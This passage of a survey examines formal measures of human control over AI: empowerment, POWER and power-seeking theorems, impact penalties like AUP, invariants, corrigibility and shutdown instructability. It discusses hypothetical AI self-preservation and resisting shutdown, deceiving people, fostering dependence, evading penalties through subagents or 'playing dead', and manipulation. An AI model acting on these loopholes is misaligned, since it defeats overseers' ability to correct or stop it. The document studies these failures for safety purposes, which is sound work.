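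Heitzig and Potham reply that the AI behaves in this way only when doing so increases human power as the formula measures it, so it isn't clear that the behaviour is undesirable. This is hard to accept for a specification of human control, because the resident's right to switch the assistant off would depend on the assistant's own estimate of how much she benefits from it, which she might want to overrule. As a partial remedy, they suggest building into the world model a small chance that the AI stops working or becomes corrupted, which would discourage it from making people dependent on it.

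The AI would be protective in other ways too. In one of the 2025 examples, a pill would put a person into a permanent coma. The pill gives her one more option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. The AI hands her the pill only if the chance of her taking it is below about one in a million per step, assuming a discount of 0.99 and a power of 100 on the scale used there. Few people would object to this, but the same reasoning applies to any irreversible choice that closes off most of a person's other options.

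### One experiment

In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham also tested the objective in a small simulated grid with one robot and one person. A locked door that the person can't open separates her from the square she wants to reach. The robot doesn't know which square that is, and every open square counts as a possible goal. Heitzig and Potham first trained a human model for each goal and then trained the robot by trial and error, with ζ = 2 and discounts of 0.99. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

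The robot learned these steps without a reward for any of them, which supports the claim that an AI can be useful without knowing what someone wants. But the test was easy. Opening the door gives the person access to more squares, so an assistant maximising empowerment should have learned to open it too. The simulated person also behaved as the robot's model predicted, because the model generated her behaviour. The 2026 paper adds proofs rather than experiments, and leaves larger tests to a follow-up.

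### What an observer could learn about her goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, connect the two measures through a third quantity they call goal revelation. Suppose an observer doesn't know which of N goals a person is pursuing and considers them equally likely. Goal revelation is the information, in bits, that the observer gains about the person's goal by watching what happens. It can't exceed log₂ N.

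Attainment power sets a minimum for it. The observer can simply guess that whichever goal came about was the one she wanted. If no two goals can come about together and none holds at the start, this guess is right at least 2^I/N of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts that success rate into a guaranteed amount of information. With e = 1 − 2^I/N as the largest possible error rate, the floor is

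B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. When I is negative, the floor is 0. Empowerment sets the maximum, because her goal can affect the world only through her actions. The full chain is

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence actually exercised ≤ empowerment

where the third term is the information that her real behaviour carries into events. (The version of empowerment in this chain lets her react as events unfold and counts the whole course of events, not just the final state.)

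If she is equally likely to want each permit, the floor under the noisy relay is 0.71 bits and the other three quantities are each 1.15 bits. Under the hidden shift, the floor is 0 and the others are each 2 bits. An observer who knows about the shift could work out exactly what she wanted each day from the wrong permit she received.

Although a high attainment power guarantees something about the other quantities, high values of those guarantee nothing about attainment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with two constructed cases. In one, an assistant chooses between two settings for a person with four possible goals and three moves. In the first setting, a board of seven switches works, but every route to her goals is blocked. At each move she can flip any switch or wait, so there are 8³ = 512 possible courses of events and her empowerment is 9 bits. In the second setting, the switches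 do not work, but she can enter any one of four rooms, each of which fulfils one goal. She can do so at any of the three moves or not at all, so there are 13 possible courses of events and her empowerment is 3.70 bits. An assistant maximising empowerment would choose the first setting, where her capability for every goal is 0, over the second, where it is 1. Adding more switches or moves can make the difference in empowerment arbitrarily large.

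The other case is a scrambled interface, a smaller version of the hidden shift. There are two possible goals, and the person has a 90% chance of attaining whichever one she pursues. Otherwise she fails, and the failure looks the same for both goals. Someone then swaps the two successful outcomes, so that pursuing one goal produces the other. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but both capabilities drop from 0.9 to 0 and the floor drops from 0.531 bits to 0. An assistant trained to maximise goal revelation could not tell the working interface from the swapped one.

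Both cases are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every state had eight actions with random chances of leading to five outcomes, and each outcome was a goal. The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of the environments, while goal revelation and the floor were highest in the same state in 41.8%.

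The paper compares this agreement with a coin flip, but that understates it, because two unrelated scores would pick the same state out of 50 only 2% of the time. The state with the highest floor was also, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. So in random environments, each quantity is a fair substitute for the next. But as the paper points out, these environments contained no irrelevant switches or swapped outcomes, which are the conditions that make the substitution fail. Agreement also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

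The paper discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, carried out the derivations, and that other AI instances helped check them. The main proof combines standard results and is short enough for a specialist to check by hand. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the three quantities is a safe objective by itself.

### Who chooses the goals?

Attainment power gives every goal on its list equal weight. The resident wants permit A on 90% of days, but an assistant that never issued A and always delivered B, C and D on request would give her log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The noisy relay gives her only 1.53 bits, although she gets A on 85% of the days she asks for it.

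Dividing one goal into several distorts the score further. If she could choose any of eight colours of paper for permit A, and each colour counted as a separate goal, an office that issued only permit A would give her 3 bits, more than the faithful relay with its four permits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may have many more variants than others, and that this allows mistakes and manipulation.

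One version needs no separate list of goals, because every state in the world model counts as one. This removes the choice of goals but makes it matter more which states the model distinguishes. It also brings back the problem of the switchboard. In three moves the person can reach 64 different arrangements of the switches, which are worth 6 bits if each is a goal. The alternative with the rooms has only five states, including the start, and is worth 2.32 bits.

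They also suggest weighting the goals by how likely the person is to have them, and letting the AI update the weights as it learns. An assistant that learned quickly would mostly help with what she seems to want, while one that learned slowly would mostly keep her options open. With suitable weights, the office that withholds A would score badly. But the AI would again have to infer what people want, which Heitzig and Potham had set out to avoid because human goals change and behaviour doesn't reveal them reliably.

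### How accurate is the human model?

The score is also very sensitive to errors about the person. If the resident has worked out the hidden shift with probability q, her capability for each permit is q, and her power is 2 + 2 log₂ q bits. At q = ½ her power is 0 bits, but an assistant that wrongly assumed she understood the office would calculate it as 2 bits and find nothing to fix. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that their guarantees apply to the modelled person, and carry over to the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

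Heitzig and Potham sketch a model in which people act partly from habit and partly by weighing their options imperfectly. An AI might estimate from observation how reliably a person weighs her options. In the 2025 paper, people expect the worst from every action that the AI has not publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption because it gives the AI a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. That is a legitimate way to design an objective, since a model meant to make an AI behave well need not be accurate. But an auditor who wants to know how much control residents actually have would need a different model, tested against how residents behave.

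### Could an AI gain by shaping the goals or the model?

Attainment power is in one respect harder to exploit than an objective based on satisfying preferences. An assistant rewarded for giving the resident what she wants could gain by persuading her to want A every day. That would not raise attainment power, because her capabilities for B, C and D count just as much after she stops wanting them.

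An AI that maximises people's power could deceive them about each other. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each has a 75% chance of reaching her goal. If only one cooperates, she has a 33% chance and the other is certain to succeed. If both defect, each has a 17% chance. Someone who expects the other to defect therefore does better by cooperating. An AI that maximises their power would make each falsely believe that the other will defect, so that both cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for any gap between people's beliefs about each other and its own predictions. The penalty would discourage this kind of deception, but someone would have to decide how large to make it.

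An AI could also influence the list of goals or the human model, especially if it helped to train them. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and goal sets, and so lead to "wishful thinking". They call for independent attempts to break the whole approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI maximising capability could exploit the choice of goals, a failure they examine in a companion manuscript. An auditor should therefore get the goals and the human model from a source other than the system being scored, and the system should have no means of changing them.

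Even with honest inputs, a specification based on attainment power alone sets no limit on the AI's own power. In another example from Heitzig and Potham, an AI opens a series of boxes containing switches that control different parts of the world. A person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. The AI gives her those and keeps the rest, because handing over switches she can't use would delay the next box. Her power grows with every box, but the AI's grows faster. If the next box opens only after the AI flips the switches it kept, it flips them without knowing what she would want for the parts of the world they control. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem as long as human power is also growing.

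## Does measuring or limiting the AI's own power protect human influence?

One way to stop an AI from gaining more power than the people it serves is to measure its power directly and limit it. This requires no list of human goals and no assumption about how well a person would pursue each one, so it avoids two of the main weaknesses of attainment power.

The main proposals build on attainable utility, which is defined relative to a goal. The goal is represented by a reward function R that gives each state a number. The attainable utility V*(s) is the total reward an agent would collect from state s if it pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards discounted by γ. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 for each day on which the assistant issues permit A, and γ = 0.996. An assistant that can issue any permit then has an attainable utility of 1 + 0.996 + 0.996² + … = 250, whether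 or not it is pursuing this goal. Once it is switched off, its attainable utility is 0.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, average attainable utility over many goals. They define an agent's POWER as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the discounted total of later rewards into a weighted average, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

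In their main example, an agent chooses between shutdown, a left room and a right room. Each state has a reward between 0 and 1, drawn uniformly and independently. After shutdown the agent stays in one state forever, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, ½. In the right room it can move between two states and stay in either, so it settles in the better one, and its POWER is the average of the better of two draws, ⅔. The left room also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them. If the other state is better, the agent can be there only every other step, and its POWER is about 0.58 when γ is close to 1. In general, an agent that can move freely among n states and stay in any of them has a POWER of n/(n + 1), or 0.8 for four states.

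Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment partly because POWER doesn't need a fixed horizon. In one of their examples, empowerment keeps changing depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even, while POWER converges to a limit.

But POWER, like empowerment, assumes that the agent knows how to use its options. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, an environment has five end states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent acting at random scores ½, one that knows how to reach the other three end states scores ¾, and one that knows everything scores ⅚. The agent's known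 policies play the same role as the human model in attainment power, and somebody has to specify them too.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Whether one state has more POWER than another depends on the distribution of goals. For example, if every goal rewards only being off, the off state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid relying on a single distribution by taking any distribution, reassigning its rewards to the states in every possible way, and counting how often each of the two states being compared has more POWER.

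For example, suppose an assistant must eventually settle in one of five states, either off or issuing one of the four permits forever. Five different rewards can be assigned to these states in 120 ways, and the off state gets the highest reward in 24 of them. An assistant that maximises its long-run average reward therefore stays on in the other 96, or 80% of cases.

The general theorems rely on a symmetry of this kind. If the options available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, then at least as many permutations give the first state more POWER as give it less. Similarly, if one action leads to a set of options that includes a copy of what another leads to, and the agent can reach those states in no other way, then the first action is optimal at least as often as the second. To prove this, Turner and colleagues swap the rewards between the smaller set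 and its copy, which turns every reward function that favours the smaller set into a different one that favours the larger.

The theorems imply that agents that maximize long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown whenever several other permanent outcomes are available. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where most reward functions on the game's states make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

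These results are exact, but they assume a finite, fully observable environment and an agent that acts optimally. They also count every permutation equally, although designers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But a specification of human influence would need a formal account of whether, when or why POWER-seeking disempowers other agents, and they acknowledge that none existed when they wrote.

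Seeking POWER also does not always coincide with acting optimally. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, includes an environment where going north leads to a POWER of ¾ and going north-east leads to ⅔. Yet going north-east is optimal with probability ⅔, and going north with probability ⅓. This can happen because POWER is an average across goals, so a move that is much better for a few goals can lead to more POWER than a move that is slightly better for many.

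### Agents that are not optimal

Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the theory to "retargetable" decision-makers, which need not be optimal and whose choices change when someone changes a parameter such as the reward function. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) considered agents that face a new environment after training.

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment will also accept it in a similar one. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. Suppose every policy whose value is within ε of the best reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches one in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided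 that it doesn't "play dead". An agent plays dead by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state and void the guarantee.

They also prove a limit on how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as inputs move away from those used in testing. This result applies to systems such as language models, which follow a fixed policy and need no reward function.

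Neither result rules out temporary resistance, since an agent that delays its shutdown can still count as safe. Gunter and colleagues argue that if an agent accepts shutdown, it could do only limited damage by seeking power in other ways, because people would stop it as soon as they noticed. This argument is reasonable for sudden damage but less reassuring for gradual disempowerment, where each loss is small and people may have come to depend on the system they would need to stop.

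### Do the theorems predict anything?

Several philosophers doubt that these theorems tell us much about real AI systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. A third claim, that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently, is stronger still. Money is useful for most people's goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. An agent can also seek POWER to help people or save whales.

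Thorstad also objects to counting permutations. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives another possible set of values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. He thinks the same applies to an AI system with a reasonable ability to learn values and reasonably good training. This is a fair objection to reading the theorems as forecasts, but it depends on how well training works, and an auditor may have no independent evidence about that.

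His "Dreamland" example matters more for specification. Suppose designers replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states that the AI can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this, the threat has an easy fix. If we instead say that a sophisticated agent would treat all these states as much the same, then counting states was a poor guide to begin with.

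Either way, POWER, like empowerment, depends on how finely the model divides the world. By the formula above, an AI that can move freely among a thousand sheep-counting states would have a POWER of 0.999, while the assistant that can put the permit office into any of four states has only 0.8. A cap on POWER would therefore restrict the sheep-counting AI before the assistant.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that they will. He replaces rewards at each step with arbitrary preferences over final outcomes, and defines one position as giving an agent more power than another if it offers a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If the wider range contains all of the narrower one, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. If the wider range also extends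 beyond the narrower one in every direction, the agent chooses that position with probability 1.

Dmitri Gallow, another critic, objects that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results, though mathematically simple, show that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power. He argues that the results also cover more specific aims, such as survival and acquiring information.

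But many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A second position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to ½, leaving ⅙ for each of the others. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 gets an expected value of 1 from the first position and ⅚ from the second. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets ⅓ from the first and ½ from the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents will choose without further information about their goals. A regulator could still calculate POWER for both positions, but the result would depend on which goals the regulator assumed.

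Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every goal, and near-absolute power is almost as good. So the theory is most informative about AI systems with a good chance of gaining that much power, and less informative about systems in a world with many strong competitors.

### Penalising changes in what the AI could do

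Impact penalties use attainable utility to restrain the AI rather than to predict its behaviour. The designer keeps the AI's main reward but subtracts a penalty whenever an action changes what the AI could achieve later.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) proposes a penalty, called relative reachability, that grows as states become less reachable for an AI than in a baseline. The paper defines a state's reachability as the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps taken to reach the state. This resembles the capability in Heitzig and Potham's measure, but for the AI instead of a person. Breaking a vase is penalized because it puts every state with an intact vase out of reach.

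Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this to attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals R₁, R₂ and so on. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the AI's attainable utility for goal i if it takes action a now and then pursues that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

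and the AI maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) is usually the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designers really want. The idea is that the AI's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together, so preserving its ability to pursue some of them should preserve its ability to pursue the right one. If the designers find a mistake in the main reward, they can correct it and the AI can still do what they meant.

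The choice of baseline strongly affects how the AI behaves:

- If the baseline is the starting state, the AI has a reason to stop changes that other people or natural processes would have caused.
- If the baseline is the world in which the AI had never acted, it has a reason to undo its own good work. An AI that earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt may then put the vase back on the belt to break.
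- AUP compares acting with doing nothing at each step, starting from the current state, which avoids both problems.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If an AI expects people to switch it off, preventing the shutdown increases its attainable utility, so a penalty on losses alone would allow it to do this.

The comparison can still miss delayed effects. Suppose an AI has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the AI stays on. If the AI does nothing now, it could still disable the switch at the next step. With γ = 0.996, the formula therefore gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch now, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. Turner and colleagues correct this by simulating several more steps of doing nothing before comparing.

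### Tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds. The AI had to avoid pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner ("options"), bumping into a person ("damage"), disabling its off-switch ("correction"), rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger ("offset"), and stopping a pallet on its way to a person ("interference"). They used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67. Every agent except the ordinary learner and one-step AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

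| Method | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, one-step comparison | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, baseline of never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalty on losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
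| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Ordinary learner, no penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The table is stronger evidence for the design choices behind AUP than for attainable utility itself, because Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalized both gains and losses. More surprisingly, they found that as few as five random goals were enough to discourage side effects that nobody had described to the AI. In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the approach in SafeLife, a set of larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, and found that a single random auxiliary goal helped the AI avoid many side effects.

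The weight λ is difficult to set. In the gridworlds, the AI never reached its goal when λ was above 1, because reaching it ended the episode and left the AI unable to do anything else. At lower values, the AI will still give up abilities whenever the reward exceeds the penalty. Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 0.01 each time it gives up 1% of its remaining abilities. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is only 0.0067, so it gives them up every time, and after 69 steps it has lost half of its original abilities.

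*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this by adjusting λ while the system runs. It replaces attainable utilities with arbitrary scoring functions and uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that keep error rates within a chosen limit. This gives a guarantee, valid for a finite amount of data, about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It is a useful advance for mistakes people can recognise and count, but it protects less against a single irreversible loss of control, which would barely affect the rate.

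An AI might also evade AUP's penalty by building a subagent, a second system that pursues the main goal without restraint and takes no orders from the AI. AUP measures only what the AI itself could achieve, so the penalty stays close to zero as long as the subagent leaves the AI's own abilities roughly as they would otherwise have been. Gunter and colleagues suggest that a definition of safe shutdown could require the AI to have created no remote subagents, but they acknowledge that this may be difficult to measure.

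### The disconnected buttons

AUP's central problem is simpler than any of these loopholes. It doesn't penalize an AI for removing a person's influence if the AI's own attainable utilities are the same as if it had done nothing. Suppose the permit-office assistant has four auxiliary goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 for every day the assistant issues a particular permit. If the assistant does nothing today, its attainable utility for each goal is 249, because it loses one day's reward out of a discounted total of 250. If it spends today disconnecting the resident's buttons, each attainable utility is also 249, because it can still issue every permit from tomorrow, so the penalty is exactly 0.

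The penalty is higher for issuing the permit she asked for. If she wants A and gets it, the assistant's attainable utility for the first goal is 250 instead of 249, so the penalty is 1. That is only a thousandth of the scale, but AUP still slightly discourages the assistant from serving her, while not discouraging it at all from taking away her influence.

AUP does better with the stop control, but only if the assistant expects her to use it, so it gives the least protection to controls that people rarely use. If she is about to press the stop control, disconnecting it greatly increases what the assistant can achieve, and AUP penalises that gain. If the assistant expects a 1% chance each day that she will press it, a comparison over nine days gives only about 9% of that penalty. If the assistant is sure that she will never press it, AUP does not penalise disconnecting it.

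AUP uses the AI's ability to pursue a goal as a proxy for people's ability to have that goal pursued. This proxy works until the AI's action removes people's means of directing it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* makes a similar criticism of AUP and relative reachability. A bystander's actions can lose much of their effect without changing either measure, because other agents can still bring about the same states.

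### Measuring from the resident's position

An obvious fix is to calculate the attainable utilities from the resident's position instead, by asking how often she would get each permit if she wanted it every day and pressed the matching button. Suppose the assistant relays requests faithfully while the buttons work and always issues A once they are disconnected. Ignoring the stop control, disconnecting the buttons reduces her attainable utility for each of B, C and D from 249 to 0. The penalty is now 747, or three quarters of the scale.

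This closes the gap, but it again requires a model of the human. If the assistant adopts the hidden shift, the penalty is very large for a resident who trusts the labels and zero for one who knows about the shift. The calculation also needs an assumption about the assistant's future behaviour. In the original formula, the AI pursues each auxiliary goal as well as it can. Under that assumption, the assistant here would issue B whenever the goal was B, so the resident would appear to have full influence even without buttons. The assistant's assumed policy must therefore not depend on a goal the resident cannot communicate.

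Penalising gains no longer makes sense either, because the assistant would then be penalised for giving the resident a fifth button that offers something new. AUP penalised gains to stop the AI from avoiding shutdown. When losses are measured from the resident's position, a penalty on losses already covers disconnecting the stop control, provided that the auxiliary goals include turning the assistant off.

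The baseline is harder to repair. Doing nothing is a safe baseline for a robot crossing a room, but when the assistant handles every request, nobody gets a permit if it permanently does nothing. Even the always-A rule is better than that. The more people depend on an AI system, the worse its inaction would be for them, and the more of their influence it could take away without falling below the baseline. To be fair, a system that has replaced an earlier service should be compared with that service or with another arrangement that people could realistically restore, and somebody other than the AI has to choose this baseline.

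### Is a cap on AI power necessary or sufficient?

Capping an AI's power is not enough to ensure that people keep their influence. An assistant that can only ever issue permit A has very little power, but if every request has to go through it, a resident has no influence over which permit she gets. Gradual disempowerment raises the same problem on a larger scale, because many systems could each stay below the cap while together replacing most human decisions.

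A cap on total power is not necessary to protect human influence either. The faithful relay leaves the resident with full influence even if the assistant could issue any permit it liked. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza in his sense. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

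But the faithful relay protects the resident only as long as the assistant follows it. If her influence has to survive any policy the assistant might adopt, the assistant's power must be limited so that it can't block her requests or disable her stop control. The limit has to apply to those particular abilities, because an assistant with a single switch that cuts off the buttons could remove all her influence, while an AI confined to Dreamland could have enormous POWER without threatening anyone.

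The strongest argument for a more general cap is that people will make mistakes when they specify human influence. They may leave out an important goal or misjudge how well people understand a system. An AI with modest power can do less harm as a result of these mistakes, and people have a better chance of correcting it. AUP can discourage some of this harm with random auxiliary goals, and when shutdown is imminent it removes much of the benefit of resisting. A cap would also keep AI systems away from near-absolute power, where, according to Tarsney's argument, the incentives to seek more are strongest. These are good reasons to combine a cap with a minimum level of influence for people, measured from their own position and against a baseline that the AI can't change.

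## Can retained oversight be written as an invariant?

Designers will sometimes choose the wrong minimum level of human influence or the wrong cap on an AI's power. People then need to be able to notice the mistake and stop the system. For the permit office, a designer might specify this as "the stop control works in every state the office can reach". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly defines interruptibility as operators being able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions "at any point", and the agent being unable to tamper with the means of doing so.

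A condition that holds in every reachable state is an invariant. There are usually too many reachable states to list, so verifiers look for an inductive invariant, which has to pass two tests:

1. It holds in every state in which the system may start.
2. If it holds in a state, it still holds after any step the model permits.

A condition that passes both tests holds after one step, therefore after two, and so on for as long as the system runs. The verifier has to check each kind of step but not every possible history.

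Suppose the assistant can issue permits, update its own software and, if it has access to the building's wiring, disconnect the stop control. The condition "the stop control works" fails the second test because an assistant with access to the wiring can disconnect a working control in one step. The condition fails even if the assistant never gets that access, since the test covers every state that satisfies the condition, including unreachable ones. The usual repair is to strengthen the condition to "the stop control works and the assistant has no access to the wiring". The stronger condition passes if no permitted step, including a software update, gives the assistant access.

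An invariant of this kind avoids two earlier difficulties. A log can't show whether an unused control works, but a model specifies, for each state, whether pressing the control would remove the assistant. The second test also covers every permitted step, so the result holds whatever policy the assistant adopts.

But a working button is not enough. A resident has no reason to press it if she doesn't know that the assistant is misbehaving, and she can't realistically press it if she would lose all her permits by doing so.

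### Why an AI might resist correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would normally have reasons to resist them. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes the paper's four requirements. The system must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. This last requirement is an informal version of the inductive step, since every successor must be corrigible too. According to the abstract in *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, no proposal had yet met all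 the requirements and the problem remained "wide-open".

The definition also does not specify who may correct the AI. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that people could use a correction channel to redirect an AI from a broadly beneficial goal to private interests.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an early proposal for an AI that has no incentive to prevent people from pressing its switch or to cause them to press it. Suppose an assistant expects a total reward of 250 if it keeps running and 0 if someone switches it off. If the designers give it a reward of 250 whenever someone presses the switch, it gains nothing by interfering. But it also plans as if the instruction to shut down will never come. Carey and Everitt explain that it therefore has no reason to maintain equipment used only during shutdown, to make sure it receives the right instruction, or to avoid creating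 subagents that won't stop. A later version, causal indifference, makes the AI prepare for both instructions while ignoring its influence on which one it gets. This fixes the subagent problem but still gives the AI no reason to inform people properly.

The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, relies instead on an AI's uncertainty about whether a person would welcome an action it is considering. The AI can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The expected value is 2 for acting, 0 for switching off, and 6 for waiting if the person always decides correctly, so the AI waits.

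If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. With these payoffs, the AI prefers waiting only while the person's error rate is lower than the probability that the action is bad. Once it is 97% sure the action is good, it will overrule someone who makes mistakes 5% of the time.

The incentive to defer is not an invariant, because learning can remove it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also notes, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had, that an AI that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an AI that shares the person's aims to resist shutdown.

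### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define good shutdown behaviour without saying how the AI should reason. Their model has five stages. The AI acts, which may influence the person. The person then asks it to shut down or doesn't, the AI decides whether to comply, it shuts down or fails to, and the person ends up with utility U. Complying and shutting down are separate stages because an AI that has handed its work to subagents might comply without the work stopping. A utility of 0 is neutral, and a policy is beneficial if the person's expected utility under it is at least 0.

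They call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the person asked for shutdown, it would certainly happen. Formally, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where S = 0 means shutdown and do(H = 0) means that we set the request to "shut down" whatever the person would really have said. The condition therefore covers requests she never makes.
- Vigilance: the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, it has a higher expected utility than the AI's actual policy. She may also ask when it isn't necessary.
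- Caution: if the AI always shut down, the person's expected utility would still be at least 0.

The proof that such a policy is beneficial is short. Whatever the person knows when she decides, she does at least as well as she would after a shutdown. If shutdown would be better, she asks for it and the AI obeys, so she gets the value of shutdown. If it wouldn't be better, the AI's policy is at least as good as shutdown. Caution ensures that a shutdown is worth at least 0 on average, so the policy is too.

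Without caution, an AI could satisfy the other two conditions by making itself indispensable. Suppose the permit assistant lets the direct service decay until using the stop control lowers the resident's payoff by 1.5 instead of 0.2. Stopping is then worth −0.5 to her even if she gets the right permit. She has no reason to stop an assistant whose result is worth more than −0.5 to her, although the control works and she is fully informed.

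Whether caution rules this out depends heavily on where the modeller sets zero. If having no permit and making no effort counts as 0, the effort of stopping could rise from 0.2 to 1 without violating the condition. By then a vigilant resident would put up with an assistant that almost never issued the right permit. Carey and Everitt let the modeller set zero at whatever level is required, and setting it at the original value of stopping, 0.8, would prevent this increase.

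They also formalise non-obstruction, a test of control that Turner proposed in 2020 for whether an AI would still serve people if they changed their minds. A modeller lists possible changes in a person's values and how each would change her behaviour. The AI is non-obstructive if, after every change on the list, she would do at least as well with the AI running as she would if it were shut down.

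Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance. One direction follows from the argument above. For the other, they take a policy that might disobey or let vigilance lapse, and construct values for which that failure is arbitrarily bad. Both conditions must therefore hold with probability one. The theorem doesn't require caution, so an indispensable assistant can be non-obstructive.

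An AI can also stop at the right times without being under anyone's control. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks, yet shuts down whenever she would be better off with it off. If she came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's policy would be worth −1 to her, compared with 0 for shutdown.

The three conditions also allow some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person wouldn't stop it, because the overall effect is positive. Gradual disempowerment could involve many such trade-offs, each worth accepting on its own.

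They acknowledge a more basic difficulty, which is that the definitions of vigilance and caution include the person's true utility function. An algorithm that enforced the conditions exactly would need this function as an input, and designers who knew it could build an AI to maximise it instead. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan to help people judge it, or using attainable utility preservation to keep the AI's effects reversible. It is an open question whether these approximations are close enough.

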